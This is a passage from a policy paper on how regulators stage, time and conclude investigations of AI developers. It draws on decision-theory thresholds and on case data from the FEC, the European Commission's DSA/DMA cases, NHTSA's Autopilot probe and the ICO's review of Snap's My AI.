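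Kaplow says the regulator should usually start with the steps that give it the most information for the money, especially those likely to end a weak case. For Pellgrave, that means searching P-2's training data for the answer to the eighth disputed task before questioning every engineer about the second test run. The search might take a day, and if it finds the answer, the main charge fails.

A regulator that splits an investigation in two can stop halfway, but it may have to repeat some work. In Kaplow's example, a single investigation costs 10 and each half costs 6 when done separately. Stopping after the first half saves 4 and continuing costs an extra 2, so splitting reduces the average cost only if more than a third of cases end at the halfway point. De Mot, Luppi and Parisi model what the parties spend on litigation in *Are Sequential Trials Really Better*, and also find that the efficiency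 of separate trials depends on the conditions.

An AI regulator can easily split a document request, asking for one log today and the rest next week. Model testing is harder to split because much of the expense lies in arranging secure access and finding people who know how to use it. Once a regulator has done both, it should generally run all the tests it expects to need.

Kaplow says in a footnote that he does not examine speed. His rule would give the same answer for two investigations with equal costs and results, even if one took two weeks and the other two years. If people are already using a model, the regulator also needs a rule about what to do while it investigates.

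### Acting before the case is over

The basis for such a rule comes from Kaplow's discussion of decisions about future conduct, such as licences and merger approvals. In the simplest version, deterrence is not a factor, and the authority compares the harm a prohibition would prevent with the benefit that would be lost if the prohibition were a mistake. A decision to restrict a model during an investigation involves much the same comparison.

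Let p be the probability of a violation, H the harm that a restriction would prevent if there is one, and C the cost of the restriction if there isn't. The regulator should restrict the model when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides and dividing by C + H gives:

p > C / (C + H)

Suppose that suspending a model would prevent $40 million of harm if the company has broken the rules, but cost $10 million if it is innocent. Suspension then has a net expected benefit when the probability of a violation is above 10/50, or 20 percent. A milder measure, such as requiring a filter, might prevent $20 million of harm but cost an innocent company $1 million, which would lower the threshold to 1/21, or about 5 percent.

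If both measures are available, 20 percent is too low a threshold for suspension. The expected net benefit, in millions of dollars, is 50p − 10 for suspension and 21p − 1 for the filter. Suspension is better only when p exceeds 9/29, or about 31 percent. Between 5 and 31 percent, the regulator should require the filter.

Each of the 100 reports starts with a 20 percent chance of being true, which meets the threshold for a filter. If a report passes the first stage, the chance rises to 47 percent (18/38), which meets the threshold for suspension. If officials drop it, the chance falls to 3 percent, so they should remove any filter. On these figures, a regulator should act well before the investigation ends.

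In real cases, H is the easiest figure to exaggerate. Suspending a model prevents little harm if criminals can switch to an equally capable one from another company, and may prevent almost none if the developer has already published the weights. H should also include only the harm that would occur before the regulator's next decision, because the regulator can act again then. Halving H in the suspension example, from $40 million to $20 million, raises the threshold from 20 to 33 percent.

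C can grow over time. Customers may tolerate a week's interruption but move to a competitor after three months and never return. If a longer suspension doubled H to $80 million and quadrupled C to $40 million, the threshold would again be 33 percent. This is a good reason for emergency orders to expire unless the regulator makes a new finding, as they would under the FRONTIER Act.

Kaplow also warns that people will bring more meritless cases if they know that an authority will continue them on very little evidence. If rivals sent in another 400 unfounded reports to get filters imposed on each other's models, the probability that a report is true would fall to 4 percent (20 of 500), and even the filter would no longer pass the test. A regulator could guard against this by requiring sworn statements from competitors, or by asking for one supporting document before it acts.

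### Whether the penalty exceeds the gain

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the probability of paying it, with a discount for delay. In symbols, breaking the rule pays when:

G > q × F / (1 + r)^t

Here G is the gain, F the penalty, q the probability of paying it, r the company's annual discount rate and t the delay in years.

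In the screening example, a reported violation has a 76.5 percent chance of ending in a finding. If people report only one violation in three, q is 25.5 percent. A penalty of $1 million, California's maximum per violation, then has an expected value of $255,000. If the company pays two years later and uses an annual discount rate of 10 percent, the expected penalty is worth about $211,000 today.

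Anthropic stated a revenue run rate of $47 billion in May 2026, or about $89,000 a minute. At that rate, $1 million is about 11 minutes of revenue, and the expected penalty is less than two and a half minutes of revenue. A run rate projects recent revenue over a whole year. The EU bases its maximum fine on the previous year's turnover, which may be far lower than the run rate if the company is growing quickly.

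A company's gain from a violation also differs from its revenue. If a company of this size skips an evaluation to release a model two weeks early, and makes an extra profit equal to 1 percent of its revenue over those two weeks, it gains about $18 million. The fine would have to be about $85 million to offset that gain.

If people reported every violation, the fine needed for deterrence would fall from $85 million to about $28 million. Cutting the delay from two years to three months would reduce it only to $72 million. Protecting whistleblowers may therefore deter more violations than speeding up the final penalty. The main reason for speed is to limit the harm that continues while the case is open.

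With two stages, a reported violator here is about 31 times as likely as a reported innocent company to receive a finding (76.5 percent against 2.5 percent). If the regulator fully investigated every report, the violator would be only 8.5 times as likely (85 percent against 10 percent). A legislature that wants large fines therefore has more reason to require a careful first stage, provided the two stages do not make the same errors.

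The formula leaves out lost customers, damage to a company's reputation and the cost of defending a case, which Kaplow counts as a separate deterrent. It also leaves out orders that delay the company. In the settlement with Larkfield, the imaginary developer from the opening example, evaluators would get four weeks with every future model before staff could use it. A company that gained two weeks by skipping an evaluation would lose more than that on its next model. Unlike a fixed fine, such an order becomes a heavier penalty as a few weeks become more valuable.

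### Escalating sanctions

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that a sanction should also depend on how the company responds to the regulator. They picture enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator begins at the bottom with persuasion and, if the company resists, moves up through warnings and civil penalties to criminal penalties. At the top, it suspends or revokes the company's licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

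The reasoning behind staged enforcement draws on game theory, particularly tit for tat, a strategy in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A company that expects to deal with the regulator for years has a reason to settle problems early, as long as the regulator has a severe sanction in reserve. Most cases should then end in the early stages, at little expense.

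Pellgrave's regulator could combine this with staged findings. Even if it were certain that Pellgrave broke its framework, it could begin with a warning, because the harshness of its response depends on Pellgrave's conduct rather than on the strength of the evidence. South Korea's corrective orders resemble the lower part of the pyramid, but its fines are small, so it has almost no severe penalties for the top.

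Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in 2008 that the pyramid's gradual escalation may be unsuitable for potentially catastrophic risks, where a regulator may need to start near the top. They also doubted that a regulator could easily return to friendly persuasion after punishing a company. Karen Yeung objected that the pyramid is unfair because two companies that commit the same breach can receive different sanctions if one is more cooperative. Christine Parker, who studied Australia's competition regulator, warned that tough enforcement may lead businesses to lobby against the regulator if they do not accept that a breach is morally serious.

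The objection about catastrophic risk is the most important one for frontier AI. Four steps of 30 days each would take 120 days, during which two newer models would typically have taken the lead in Epoch AI's index. But a regulator can escalate punishment slowly and still protect the public quickly. It could require Pellgrave to switch on P-2's filter within a day, without a fine or a public accusation, and decide later whether Pellgrave deserved punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite's approach otherwise fits the industry fairly well, since a regulator will deal repeatedly with the same few frontier developers.

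### Politics, secrecy and strategic delay

Kaplow mainly analyzes which rules would best serve society, but a real official may have other aims. He acknowledges that governments sometimes pursue political opponents, and that officials may choose targets for publicity before running for higher office. An investigation can do serious damage even if the regulator later drops it. Preliminary scrutiny by someone other than the regulator can therefore be worthwhile even when a calculation of errors and costs weighs against it. This adds to the case for an outside check on California's attorney general.

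Secrecy makes p hard to estimate because the company controls most of the evidence. A developer with a damaging test log has an incentive to answer slowly or incompletely. If the law requires the company to keep that log, a failure to produce it should raise the regulator's estimate of p. Without such a duty, the log may be missing only because an engineer deleted an old file. Secrecy can also weaken deterrence, because companies will probably underestimate the probability of punishment if the regulator settles most cases confidentially.

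The formulas treat delay as a fixed number, but a company can often choose how long a case takes. Suppose a developer earns an extra $500,000 a day by running a model without its promised filter. If its lawyers can prolong the investigation by 20 days at a cost of $1 million, the company makes a net gain of $9 million from the delay. A fixed fine at the end doesn't change that gain, but a daily penalty would make the delay unprofitable if it is large enough and the company expects to pay it.

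Requiring a filter early in a case can change a developer's incentive to stall, even before any penalty is imposed. If the filter stays on until the case ends, an innocent developer will want to produce its logs as soon as possible, and a guilty one earns nothing extra by stalling. The regulator then has less reason to hurry, so the requirement should lapse on a set date unless an official outside the investigation renews it.

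## How long staged cases take and how they end

Under the hypothetical figures above, about 12 days of screening is enough to cancel the benefit of a first stage. Two regulators that work in stages publish enough dates to measure actual delays. The FEC took an average of 696 days on the cases it closed between fiscal years 2020 and 2025. The European Commission took between 394 and 858 days to fine six companies under its two main laws on large digital platforms. Almost none of these cases involved AI, although one open case concerns Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

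### From complaint to closure at the FEC

The figures in this table come from the FEC's *Status of Enforcement 3rd Qtr 2026* (2026), a memorandum to the commissioners that the agency published with the case names removed. The FEC's fiscal year runs from October to September.

| Fiscal year | Cases closed | Average days from receipt to closure | Investigations closed | Average days per investigation | Cases with a probable cause finding |
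|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 37 | 530 | 8 | 549 | 0 |
| 2021 | 194 | 852 | 22 | 660 | 2 |
| 2022 | 245 | 811 | 9 | 862 | 2 |
| 2023 | 116 | 632 | 6 | 437 | 1 |
| 2024 | 134 | 584 | 1 | 932 | 2 |
| 2025 | 154 | 502 | 4 | 560 | 0 |
| 2026, to June | 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |

Much of this time passes before the first finding. In fiscal 2025, cases waited an average of 132 days after the last reply before staff lawyers took them up. The lawyers then took an average of 128 days to send the commissioners a report recommending whether to find reason to believe. The two averages cover slightly different groups of cases, but together they suggest that commissioners could not vote until about eight and a half months after the last reply.

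Few cases reach an investigation. The FEC began 26 investigations in the six years to September 2025, and the 50 it finished in that period lasted 649 days on average.

If Pellgrave's tester had complained about P-2's missing filter under this procedure on 1 April 2026, the commissioners would have received the staff report in early January 2027, allowing 20 days for notice and reply. Even if they had voted the day it arrived, an investigation of average length would not have ended until October 2028. By then, at the recent pace, about 19 newer models would have led Epoch AI's index.

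The low average for 2020 is misleading because the FEC closed only 37 cases that year. It lacked the four-commissioner quorum it needs to vote for most of that time. The average rose above 800 days over the next two years as commissioners worked through the backlog.

### Settlements, dismissals and tied votes

Most FEC cases end without a settlement. The FEC (2026) reports closing 870 cases from fiscal 2020 to 2025, in annual statistics that count cases slightly differently. Of these, 150 (17 percent) ended in a conciliation agreement, with an average penalty of about $36,000.

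The other 83 percent include dismissals, findings of no reason to believe, and cases that failed because commissioners split 3–3. Over those six years, commissioners dismissed 214 cases, equal to about a quarter of all closures, through a priority system that lets staff propose a quick end to minor or weak complaints. Neither set of statistics includes a count of tied votes, so they don't show how many well-supported complaints failed for lack of one more vote.

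Commissioners have long disagreed about what the ties mean. Ellen Weintraub, then the FEC's Democratic chair, said in The Hill's *Election agency limps into 2020 cycle* that half the commissioners did not agree with the agency's mission. Republicans have argued that Democrats overstep the law and stifle free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The federal agency that enforces campaign finance laws can’t even meet. Why?* (2020).

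The FEC handles late and missing campaign reports through its shorter fine procedure, and these cases end quite differently. It closed 1,316 of them in the same six years and imposed a fine in 77 percent. They mostly depend on whether a report was filed on time. The same would be true of a case over a frontier developer's late incident report, which a regulator could reasonably punish in one step.

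The FEC settled three-quarters of its ordinary cases in fiscal 1985 to 1989. That share has since fallen, probably partly because the agency has handled simple reporting violations under a separate, shorter procedure from 2000 onward.

Respondents usually settle before the second finding, probable cause. In six years, the FEC found probable cause in only seven cases and approved about 150 settlements, of which six came after such a finding. The finding therefore works mainly as a threat, and most cases end before reaching it. Those that do reach it can take very long. The three settlements approved after a probable cause finding in fiscal 2022 took an average of 841 days to negotiate, although the statute allows 90.

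### Nineteen months without a quorum

The FEC has not been able to make either finding since it lost its quorum at the end of April 2025. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reports that one Republican commissioner resigned in January 2025 to work for the vice president, President Trump removed Weintraub a few weeks later, and a second Republican resigned by the end of April. A third Republican left in October, so only two Democrats remain.

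In the 12 months before the loss, the FEC closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties. Since then it has not voted to resolve any cases or approved any new penalties. Complaints keep arriving, and the number of open cases rose from 195 in the FEC's *Status of Enforcement First Quarter 2026* (2026) to 253 in its *Status of Enforcement 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) and 307 by the end of June. At the earlier pace, the FEC would need about 20 months to clear them, even with no new complaints.

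Staff have continued to write reports that nobody can vote on. At the end of June 2026, 155 were waiting, and half of them had waited at least 278 days. The missing quorum explains only part of the delay. The commissioners received 18 of the reports while they could still vote, and postponed decisions on seven of them. The oldest complaint in the queue dates from August 2022, and staff did not finish the report on it until June 2025.

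As of the third-quarter memorandum, 95 matters were within 18 months of the end of the five-year limitation period for civil penalties. The FEC has redacted the dates, so the public cannot see whether any have expired. In March 2020, during the agency's previous long loss of a quorum, 90 of its more than 300 pending cases were due to expire within 18 months.

Trump nominated two Republicans to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in February 2026. *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that former Republican commissioners wrote to the Senate majority leader, John Thune, to urge their confirmation. By then the FEC had gone 19 months without a quorum, according to UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months*, which relays reporting by The Independent and The New York Times. Confirming both nominees would give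 the FEC exactly four members, so any one of them could block a case.

### The European Commission's cases by date

The next table covers two EU laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) makes large online platforms responsible for risks such as illegal content, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts how the most powerful platforms treat competitors and business users. The DSA dates come from a European Commission list updated on 6 November 2026, and the day counts for open cases run to that date.

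| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | Outcome | Days to preliminary findings | Days from there to outcome | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite rewards (DSA) | 22 Apr 2024 | None | Commitments, 5 Aug 2024 | – | – | 105 |
| Apple, App Store (DMA) | 25 Mar 2024 | 24 Jun 2024 | €500 million fine, 23 Apr 2025 | 91 | 303 | 394 |
| Meta, use of personal data for ads (DMA) | 25 Mar 2024 | 1 Jul 2024 | €200 million fine, 23 Apr 2025 | 98 | 296 | 394 |
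| Temu (DSA) | 31 Oct 2024 | 28 Jul 2025 | €200 million fine, 28 May 2026 | 270 | 304 | 574 |
| TikTok, advertising records (DSA) | 19 Feb 2024 | 15 May 2025 | Commitments, 5 Dec 2025 | 451 | 204 | 655 |
| X (DSA) | 18 Dec 2023 | 12 Jul 2024 | €120 million fine, 5 Dec 2025 | 207 | 511 | 718 |
| Google, Search and Play (DMA) | 25 Mar 2024 | 19 Mar 2025 | €890 million in fines, 23 Jul 2026 | 359 | 491 | 850 |
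| AliExpress (DSA) | 14 Mar 2024 | 18 Jun 2025 | €550 million fine, 20 Jul 2026 | 461 | 397 | 858 |
| Meta, Facebook and Instagram (DSA) | 30 Apr 2024 | 24 Oct 2025 | Open | 542 | – | 920 so far |
| TikTok, addictive design (DSA) | 19 Feb 2024 | 6 Feb 2026 | Open | 718 | – | 991 so far |
| X, Grok (DSA) | 26 Jan 2026 | None | Open | – | – | 284 so far |

For the six companies that the Commission fined, the median time from opening to decision was 646 days, long enough for the leader on Epoch's index to change about 13 times. The median time from opening to the preliminary findings against the company was 239 days, and the median from those findings to the fine was longer, at 351 days.

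These medians are probably too low, because slow cases are more likely to still be open. Meta's DSA case and TikTok's addictive design case have both lasted longer than any of the completed ones. The durations in the table also start at the opening of proceedings, although the Commission usually requests information first. Temu received a request for information 125 days before its case opened, and AliExpress received one 129 days before.

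A fine does not always end a case either. The Commission accepted X's action plan 222 days after fining the company, and Temu's 151 days after its fine. X's users waited more than two and a half years after the case opened for an approved plan to fix the problems.

Splitting a case can end part of it sooner. On 18 June 2025 the European Commission made some of AliExpress's commitments binding and issued preliminary findings on the issues still in dispute. Those issues took another 13 months. TikTok had received five separate sets of preliminary findings by November 2026. One set, described in the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, concerns recommendations that draw users into "rabbit holes".

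A company may also change its conduct long before the decision. TikTok suspended the rewards in TikTok Lite two days after the Commission opened that case and said it might order interim measures. Google had already begun testing changes to its search results when the Commission fined it, according to IT-Online's *Google hit with $1bn fine in Europe* (2026). The total days in the table therefore overstate how long some users waited for an improvement.

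The Commission also chooses which companies to pursue. Amazon had answered three requests for information by November 2026 without facing proceedings. If the Commission opens mainly cases it expects to win, their length is weak evidence of how long it would take to clear an innocent company. Every DSA case on its list that ended after preliminary findings ended with a fine or commitments. The preliminary findings may be accurate, or the Commission may seldom change its mind. Cases that ended with commitments can't show which, because commitments settle a case without a finding of infringement.

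### The Grok case

The Grok investigation is the closest of these to a case against a frontier developer. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that on 31 December 2025 users began asking the chatbot to undress women and children in real photographs. X restricted the feature on 8 January 2026. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse appearing on the platform in late 2025 and early 2026.

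The Commission opened its case on 26 January, 18 days after the restriction. It already knew of some problems with Grok, because it had asked X in September 2025 about antisemitic posts from the chatbot's account, as reported in Sigmalive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*. The Commission is investigating, among other things, whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions before adding them to the platform. It could also inspect the company, interview people or impose interim measures, according to the Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*.

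The Commission had listed no further step in the case by early November. On 3 December, 311 days into the case, Vergnolle still described its outcome as pending. The Commission took 207 days to issue preliminary findings against X in the earlier case, so this one is already slower to reach that stage.

Part of the Grok case should be simple. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok. If the law required X to include it, the Commission can prove the omission with the reports alone. The dispute is over whether Grok counts as either part of X's service or a related system, and Vergnolle concludes that it must be one or the other. That is a legal question, which the Commission can answer without testing any version of the model. It could issue preliminary findings on the missing assessment now and keep investigating Grok's safeguards separately.

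### Why the cases take so long

Official dates don't show what delayed each step, so attributing the delay to particular causes involves some guesswork. The minimum time the law guarantees for replies is clearly a small part of it. The two written replies in an FEC case take 30 days in total, about 4 percent of the average case's length. The AI Act guarantees a company 21 days to answer preliminary findings, while the platforms in the table were fined a median of 351 days after such findings.

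The prospect of a hostile reply may delay a case more than the reply itself. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that when the Commission issued its findings on addictive design, TikTok called them "categorically false" and promised to challenge them by every available means. Officials who expect to defend a decision in court will check it more carefully, and some of that extra time is well spent.

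Understaffing better explains the long wait before the FEC's first vote. Its enforcement division had 59 full-time lawyers in 2010 and 41 by 2019, according to The Hill. Over nearly the same period, open cases rose from 100 to 329, according to Issue One's *Federal Election Commission discusses then tables proposal*. Open cases per lawyer rose from fewer than two to about eight, although deadlocked commissioners also contributed to the backlog. The European Commission, by contrast, added 51 people to its Digital Services Act work in 2024, when it also sent about 100 requests for information and opened nine proceedings, according to Euronews (2025).

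Disputes over documents are harder to measure. Thirteen months after opening its first case against X, the Commission was still ordering the company to keep documents, answer questions and give access to its technical interfaces. The FEC's investigations averaged 649 days, which must include some time spent arguing over subpoenas, but its statistics do not separate this from the time staff spent reading what they had received. Disputes over access could easily take longer in a case about a frontier model, because the evidence may include the model's weights.

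Political pressure probably affects some cases a great deal and others not at all. Kirkwood (2026), in *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine*, recounts reports that the Commission delayed its Google decision because officials feared Trump's reaction, which EU officials deny. The Commission took 456 days longer to fine Google than to fine Apple and Meta, although it opened all three cases on the same day. However, more than half of that delay had built up by the time of the preliminary findings, and Google kept proposing changes that officials had to assess. The Commission also fined Apple and Meta when Trump was already president. Later cases still face the threat of retaliation. Trump threatened new tariffs on the EU after an earlier fine against Google in September 2025, according to Mint's *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine over search, play store breaches*.

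### What the slow procedure protects

Defenders of the FEC's design accept some deadlock in exchange for the four-vote rule's protection against partisan prosecutions. Michael Toner, a Republican former chairman, defended the rule on that ground in The Hill. The two remaining commissioners, both Democrats, did much the same in the National Law Review's *Inside the Federal Election Commission*, although the lack of a quorum now keeps them from doing much of their job.

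In the weeks before the November 2026 election, candidates and their allies kept filing complaints against one another with an agency that could not act on them, presumably in part for the publicity. If a complaint alone could justify a public order, every campaign would have a reason to file one, and so would rival AI developers. The low settlement rate may therefore mean that the first vote is removing weak accusations, as intended, but without a count of tied votes, it is impossible to say how often.

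This defence applies mainly to accusations and penalties. It is much weaker for a confidential request to preserve test logs, because a rival would have nothing to publicise.

### Which delays a deadline could shorten

A statutory deadline works best on decisions that officials are able to make but keep postponing. FEC commissioners, for example, had already put off votes on seven reports, and a rule requiring a vote within 30 days of a staff report would have forced decisions while they still had a quorum. Steven Walther, then a commissioner, proposed requiring earlier votes but withdrew the idea because he knew he did not have four votes for it, according to Issue One. Under the rules at the time, a case could sit for up to four years before the agency had to act.

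A deadline for finishing a case needs a consequence for missing it. The DMA tells the Commission to "endeavour" to finish a case within 12 months of opening it. The Commission missed that target by about a month with Apple and Meta and by 16 months with Google, and nothing happened as a result. The 90-day limit on the FEC's conciliation has evidently had little effect either.

Ending a case because it missed a deadline can do more harm than the delay. In 2023 New Jersey retroactively cut the period in which its election commission could fine a candidate's campaign committee from ten years to two. *Remade ELEC board meets for the first time* (NJ Spotlight News, 2023) reports that the newly appointed commissioners' first action was to dismiss 107 complaints. If an AI law ended every case that missed a deadline, a developer that controlled the evidence could end a case against it just by stalling.

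A deadline also cannot make up for missing commissioners or staff. In January 2026 a federal court ruled that the FEC had unreasonably delayed its answer to a petition for new rules, but the agency no longer had enough commissioners to adopt any. A strict deadline for staff reports could even do harm, because lawyers with eight cases each might meet it by recommending more dismissals.

If a frontier AI regulator misses a deadline, the investigation should continue, but the delay should not trigger a penalty for the company. If the commissioners have not voted within 30 days of a staff report, staff could be allowed to demand specific documents and require a model snapshot, while fines and public findings would still need a vote. The limitation period should stop running whenever the regulator lacks a quorum. A judge could approve a temporary safeguard on the model, since a judge can act even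 when every seat on the commission is empty.

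## Investigations of products that changed while the case ran

A company under investigation can change its software every few weeks, so the product may be different by the time the regulator reaches a decision. Two regulators have published unusually detailed records of such cases. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) spent more than two and a half years investigating Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, spent 11 months investigating My AI, a chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat.

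### From a dozen crashes to a recall

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, but the driver must supervise it at all times. NHTSA examines a suspected defect in a preliminary evaluation, which it can then upgrade to an engineering analysis. For Tesla, that analysis included the agency's own vehicle tests. NHTSA usually aims for a recall, in which the manufacturer declares a safety defect and fixes it. Tesla can often make the fix by sending new software to its cars over the internet.

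| Date | Step | Vehicles | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2021 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation | 765,000 | 11 at emergency scenes |
| 8 June 2022 | NHTSA upgrades the case to an engineering analysis | 830,000 | 191 reviewed closely, 106 kept |
| 12 December 2023 | Tesla files a recall | 2,031,220 | – |
| 25 April 2024 | NHTSA closes the engineering analysis | 2,031,220 | 956 reviewed, 467 kept |
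| 25 April 2024 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into the remedy | 2,031,220 | 20 in cars with the new software |

The case began after Teslas drove into emergency vehicles parked at the scenes of earlier accidents. NHTSA knew of eleven such collisions when it opened the case and counted twelve in its first letter to the company, on 31 August (NHTSA, 2021). The collisions injured 17 people and killed one, according to K-LOVE's *Tesla Chastised For Not Issuing Recall On Autopilot System*.

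About six weeks into the case, Tesla sent some cars an update that helped them detect flashing emergency lights in the dark, but did not file a recall. In a letter dated 12 October, NHTSA (2021) told Tesla that a manufacturer whose update mitigates a dangerous defect must also file a recall notice within five working days after it knew or should have known of the defect. The agency asked whether Tesla intended to file one and, if not, why. It also asked whether the update would have changed the timing or outcome of each crash already under investigation.

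Other regulators should copy that last question. If Tesla said the new software would have prevented a crash, it would come close to admitting that the old software was defective, but if it said the new software would have made no difference, it could hardly claim to have fixed the problem.

By June 2022 NHTSA had found 16 collisions with emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. Where there was video, the scene ahead was visible for an average of eight seconds before the impact, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). Most of these drivers had apparently passed Autopilot's attention check, which detected whether their hands were on the wheel. NHTSA said that a driver's misuse of the system does not rule out a defect, particularly if the design makes the misuse foreseeable.

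NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports that 211 of the 467 crashes kept in the engineering analysis were frontal collisions that an attentive driver could have avoided or made less severe. These collisions killed 14 people. In another 145 crashes the car left a slippery road, and in 111 the driver had unknowingly switched off the steering function. NHTSA also requested information from twelve other manufacturers and concluded that Tesla was an outlier because it combined permissive automation with weak checks on the driver.

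This combination was a design fault, and NHTSA found the same crash pattern in every Tesla model and hardware version. An update for emergency lights would not have fixed it. The agency began presenting its findings to Tesla on 16 October 2023, and eight weeks later Tesla filed a recall for every model with any version of Autopilot.

### Testing the remedy after closing the case

NHTSA ended the engineering analysis because Tesla had filed a recall. It already doubted that the recall had worked, so it opened a recall query, a separate inquiry into the remedy, on the same day. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), 20 crashes of the same three kinds happened after Tesla deployed the new software.

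NHTSA explained its other doubts in a letter, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). One part of the remedy was meant to make it obvious when a driver had accidentally cancelled the steering function. That part was off by default on cars already on the road, and drivers could switch it on or off while moving. In tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Since the recall, Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of another part of the remedy and released two updates outside the recall, one to address skidding on wet roads and one to address collisions in turn lanes.

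Some of the two million cars would crash even with a good system, so without mileage data, the twenty crashes are weak evidence that the remedy failed. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, and for the software version each car was running when it crashed. Tesla faced penalties of up to $27,168 per violation per day if it did not answer fully and on time.

The answers were due on 1 July 2024. After extensions, NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla until 4 September to send the last documents about the updates outside the recall. By then the query had been open for 132 days, longer than the agency's 120-day target for completing a recall query.

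### An agency that misses its own deadlines

NHTSA usually missed its target times for defect investigations. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) audited 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019 and found that 26 had missed their targets, as had seven of eight in a smaller sample from 2021. According to DOT OIG's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), preliminary evaluations in the older sample had been open for an average of 617 days against a target of 120, and engineering analyses for 1,001 days against a target of 365. These averages understate the full durations because 11 of the 27 investigations were still open. In the Autopilot case, the preliminary evaluation took 299 days and the engineering analysis took 687.

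NHTSA's staff blamed limited resources, heavy correspondence, managers' reviews and extensions for manufacturers. They also said leaders needed time to word petition rejections tactfully. The defects office grew from 54 to 88 employees between 2016 and 2021 but opened about as many preliminary evaluations and engineering analyses as before. That comparison is a little unfair, since manufacturers often start a recall before NHTSA opens an investigation. In 2019 the office opened 88 investigations and oversaw 966 recalls.

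The auditors also found documents missing from 22 of the 24 older files they could check. If nobody records what a company said in a meeting about an update, later investigators cannot compare that statement with what the update did.

The harm caused by the delay is hard to estimate. Between August 2022 and August 2023, after upgrading the Autopilot case, NHTSA gathered reports of 216 more crashes in the three categories, four of them fatal. An earlier recall would have prevented some of these crashes, but probably not all, since another 20 crashes happened after the actual recall.

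### Snap's fifth risk assessment

UK law requires a company to assess the risks to people before using their data in a way likely to put them at high risk, for example with a new technology. Snap launched My AI, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT technology, for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for all UK users on 19 April. More than a third of its daily users in the first seven weeks were aged 13 to 17.

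The ICO first asked informally for Snap's risk assessment, and Snap declined to share it because the document was still changing. The ICO had complete copies of all four versions within 17 days of a formal demand on 19 May, according to its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024). All four versions rated the remaining risk to teenagers as "high", which would have obliged Snap to consult the ICO before launch.

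On 6 October the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice. It contained provisional findings that Snap had broken the law, and a draft order for Snap to stop using UK users' data for My AI until the ICO confirmed in writing that a new assessment was adequate. The ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) warned readers not to conclude that there had been any breach. Snap sent a fifth assessment 47 days after the notice. The ICO held a hearing in December and closed the case on 21 May 2024 without an enforcement notice.

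The preliminary notice led to substantial changes, although it ordered none. Snap's earlier assessments had given one-word risk ratings, while the fifth explained seven risks in detail, with the measures against each. In December Snap revised the notice that people see when they first use My AI, from which it had removed a warning against sharing sensitive information earlier in the year. By February parents could switch the chatbot off on their teenagers' accounts. According to Slaughter and May's *Insights from the ICO's Snap decision on genAI enforcement*, the ICO worked collaboratively with Snap to reduce the risks, though the threat of losing My AI in the UK probably helped.

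Some safeguards in the fifth assessment were older than the notice. Snap had told the ICO in July, for instance, that it informed OpenAI when a user was aged 13 to 17. The notice clearly improved Snap's paperwork, but its effect on the chatbot is less certain.

The ICO found that Snap had an adequate assessment "as of 22 November 2023". It called the earlier versions cursory, but did not decide whether Snap had broken the law by launching My AI with a weaker assessment. It accepted a senior executive's signed statement that the "high" rating, which appeared in all four versions, was a mistake. It made no finding on whether Snap kept users' data for too long, or whether Snap was right to predict that people would be more cautious with My AI than with ordinary search. The decision describes no test of the chatbot.

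A company could reasonably conclude that it may launch first and write a proper assessment once the regulator objects. The ICO (2024) called the case a "warning shot for industry" and said it would use its full powers, including fines. The warning would have been stronger if the ICO had ruled on the February assessment, even without a fine. But an enforcement notice orders future action, and after November the ICO had nothing left to order. An AI regulator should make separate findings about the product at release and the product now, so that a company cannot erase a past breach by fixing its product.

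### When a finding covers only one version

Both regulators made findings about something the company had since changed. NHTSA's defect finding concerned Autopilot as it was before the recall. The ICO approved Snap's fifth assessment three months after Snap reported further changes to it.

NHTSA handled the changes better because it had defined its case by what the system did. In its October 2021 letter, NHTSA described the case as covering all software and hardware that gave any Tesla partial automation under a driver's supervision. Autopilot therefore stayed under investigation however often Tesla updated it, and the number of vehicles covered by the case more than doubled.

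The definition did not cover Tesla's next product, though. When NHTSA sorted the 956 crashes, it set aside 75 that involved Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced system, and excluded FSD from the recall query. In October 2025 it opened a separate case about FSD cars running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that this case covered 2.9 million vehicles, that Tesla introduced a new version of FSD the same autumn, and that NHTSA gave the company five more weeks to answer its questions.

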